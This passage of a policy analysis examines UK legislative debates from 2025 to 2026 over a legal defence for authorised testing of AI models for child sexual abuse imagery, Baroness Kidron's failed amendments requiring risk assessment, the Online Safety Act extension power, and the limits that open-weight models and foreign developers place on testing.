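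In the Lords debate of November 2025, the crossbencher Lord Hampton supported the government's amendments. Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the bill's measures but asked how easily Parliament could future-proof them (Hansard). The most persistent critic was Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who had campaigned on this subject since 2023. She agreed that a company or regulator testing a model "must not be guilty of an offence for doing so", but she objected in the debate of 2 March 2026 that the measure was "permission, not obligation" (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026).

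### The case for compulsion

Section 111 leaves testing voluntary, and it does not oblige a developer that finds a weakness to fix it. Ministers could make fixing weaknesses a condition of authorisation, but the condition would bind only companies that volunteered, and it might discourage some of them from applying.

The case for compulsory testing also assumes that the least careful developers will be the least likely to come forward. This is plausible, though there can be no direct evidence for it until the scheme opens. An applicant must pay for fees and safeguards, and may end up with a written record of its product's failures. Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer, argued that a legal duty to assess the risk would "immeasurably" help parents who sued a provider. Without such a duty, a company worried about lawsuits has some reason to avoid learning about its product's failures.

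Peers' main example was the AI chatbot of the social network X, which people had recently used to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Kidron cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that at least 23,000 of the images featured children. She also said that the risk had been on record since the previous July. If so, the company had already been warned, and more testing would have helped only if something had forced it to act on the results. Lord Russell of Liverpool, another crossbencher, similarly said that the companies "know exactly what they are doing". The example is therefore a stronger argument for requiring companies to fix weaknesses than for requiring them to look for them.

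### The proposed section 46D

Kidron's alternative would have added a section 46D to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, after the sections creating the image-generator offence. She first proposed it in November 2025 as Amendment 266 (Hansard). The Lords voted on a later version, Amendment 209, which appears in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments*.

The proposal required any provider of an online service to assess the risk that someone could use the service to create child sexual abuse images. A provider that identified a risk would have two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023 would report to Ofcom, and the rest to the National Crime Agency (NCA). An unregulated provider that failed to agree to the steps or carry them out would commit an offence and face a penalty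 of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

Lord Hanson told the Lords in November that the duty would place "unmanageable and unnecessary" burdens on the NCA and Ofcom. In March he added that it would duplicate existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. He also said the police should spend their resources on protecting children and arresting offenders. He considered the amendment unnecessary because the testing defence would help companies with the risk assessments the Online Safety Act already required, and a new government amendment would extend that Act to more AI services.

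The complaint about burdens is partly justified for the amendment as drafted. It covered every "online service", including those that did not use AI, and set no minimum level of risk for a report. Almost any general-purpose image generator carries some risk, so the NCA could have received a report from nearly every unregulated provider and then had two weeks to negotiate fixes with each. Narrower wording could have solved most of the problem, and Kidron offered to accept changes. She also pointed out that officials had used the same objections (legal challenges, operational difficulties and lack of capacity) to keep the image-generator offence out of two earlier bills, before the government adopted it.

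The claim of duplication is weaker. On the day of the vote, Hanson and Levitt acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. Services that let users share content or search the web could fall under it. Services that answered only from their own model and had no means of sharing remained unregulated, so section 46D would not have duplicated the Act for them.

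Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company carried out a superficial one. The amendment specified neither. It also did not mention testing, so a company might have complied by writing a document. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendment, said that assessments should involve auditing training data and trying to make the model fail, but the text did not include those requirements. Section 46D therefore fell some way short of the duty that Govender had requested.

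Developers also could not safely comply with a duty to test until the testing defence existed. AISI expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations, so if testing were compulsory, ministers would have to authorise many more or require developers to hand their models to a few specialist testers. Neither side addressed this difficulty in the March debate.

The amendment failed by 121 votes to 145. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the official record of the vote, shows that 139 of the 145 opponents were Labour peers. The supporters included 49 crossbenchers, 47 Liberal Democrats and 11 Conservatives. No Conservative voted against, but most of the party did not vote, and Kidron accused the opposition of "sitting on their hands". Six weeks later, 141 Conservatives voted on a different part of the bill; the support of a fifth of that number would have carried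 her amendment.

### What Parliament adopted instead

On 18 March 2026 the Lords voted 83 to 64 to approve the government's new power to extend the Online Safety Act, according to UK Parliament records. The same day they defied ministers by passing a set of Kidron's amendments making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

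One of Kidron's amendments, on terrorism and national security, went further than section 46D. It created an offence of supplying a chatbot without first assessing the risk of it producing such content, or releasing it without dealing with the risks the provider had found. The maximum sentence was five years' imprisonment (Hansard). RPC advised companies to "vigorously stress test" their safeguards against illegal use.

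The Commons rejected the offences and instead offered a progress report on the new power. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Hanson argued that criminal offences would be legally uncertain, might catch people acting in good faith, and would do little about services based overseas, where he saw some of the greatest risks (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). Kidron thanked him and Kanishka Narayan, a Commons minister, for meeting her the night before, but complained that they had agreed to meet only after tabling their alternative. She called the promised report "process, not action" (Hansard). The Lords then declined to insist on the offences by 121 votes to 115 (UK Parliament).

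The Act therefore does not contain the chatbot offences, although the law firm Wiggin wrote in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* that it created one. It also does not contain section 46D, since section 72 inserts only sections 46A to 46C. The Act retains the power, now in section 248, and the duty to report progress on it.

Section 248 could still produce much of what Kidron wanted. It allows ministers to give providers of AI services the same duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines, including risk assessment, and to let Ofcom demand information and impose fines (UK Parliament). An "AI service" is any internet service capable of generating content with AI, which includes an online image generator. However, ministers can exempt some kinds of service, and Kidron said officials had told her they intended to narrow the scope and could not guarantee that the final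 rules would cover generative AI.

She also objected on constitutional grounds. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* noted that the power extends to almost any provision of the Online Safety Act. Parliament spent years debating that Act, and a minister can now rewrite large parts of it through regulations that both Houses can reject but not amend.

The government had the better case on the design of a duty, because Ofcom already supervises risk assessments, while the NCA exists to catch criminals. But section 46D would have put a duty in the Act itself, whereas section 248 imposes no duty until ministers use it.

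### Models that anyone can download

A different objection is that testing before release, even if compulsory, does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter.

Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told MPs in March 2025 that analysts had found dozens of models trained on images of real victims. In one instance they found 128, each trained on a specific child so that offenders could make new images of that child. Some of the victims are now adults. Hanson described the generators that offenders use as fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that somebody has trained further for this purpose. The original developer may not have known about this further training.

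Testing before release can still prevent some of this harm. If a test shows that a model produces CSAM without any alteration, the developer can withhold it. A failed test can also prompt the developer to check the training data. Kidron told the Lords that Stanford University researchers had found abuse material in the data behind one open-source image model, after the BBC reported that offenders were using it. If the developer had tested the model and seen it fail, it might have found that material before release.

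For an open-weight developer, the most useful test is probably to have an authorised tester alter the model before release, as an offender might, because a release cannot be reversed. If the alteration proves easy, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own website, where the developer can block requests, check outputs and close accounts.

After releasing an open-weight model, the developer loses those controls. It cannot recall copies or make anyone install a safer version, and its testers cannot anticipate every change that others might make to the model in later years. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for one that stays on the developer's servers. For models that are already public, new tests may improve the next version but will not remove existing copies of the old one.

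Neither compulsory testing nor the Online Safety Act power would change this. A model running on an offender's own computer is not an internet service. A website that only hosts model files does not seem to be an "AI service", because it generates nothing, although the Act might cover it for other reasons. Once in force, the image-generator offence will be the more relevant measure against models that offenders have adapted. Sexton hoped that it would let the IWF get such models taken down and deter people who had been unsure whether the models were legal.

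### Developers abroad

The technology testing defence applies only to offences under UK law. If the London developer from the earlier example belonged to an American company, its staff could not safely send a test image to colleagues in California, even with authorisation, because the defence would not protect the recipient. They could send a written account of the failure instead. An American company could also supply its model to an authorised tester in Britain and never handle the images itself.

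US law is more permissive than UK law on images that only appear to show children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on such images because no real child was involved and the ban covered material that was not obscene. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes how much the two countries still differ on AI imagery.

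Testing is still legally risky in the United States. After the 2002 ruling, Congress created new offences covering obscene images of children and computer-made images indistinguishable from real ones. Images that use the likeness of an identifiable child are also illegal. A tester cannot know in advance which kind a model will produce. A long-standing federal defence covers people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, but it is of little use to someone running hundreds of tests. It is unclear whether any other country has a defence comparable to the UK's.

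Compulsory testing is also more complicated when AI companies are based abroad. Section 248 lets ministers regulate AI services provided from abroad if they have sufficient links with the UK. This was the main advantage Hanson claimed for it over new criminal offences. Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause in a separate cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

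Yet in early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of the most advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. His position is compatible with the CSAM testing law, since a power to test a company's model is different from a rule that every company must have its model tested. Reynolds was also discussing advanced AI in general, and his warning is less persuasive for CSAM. The Online Safety Act already requires many foreign services to deal with such material if they want British users, and a duty to check for it would demand much less than a general test of everything a model can do.
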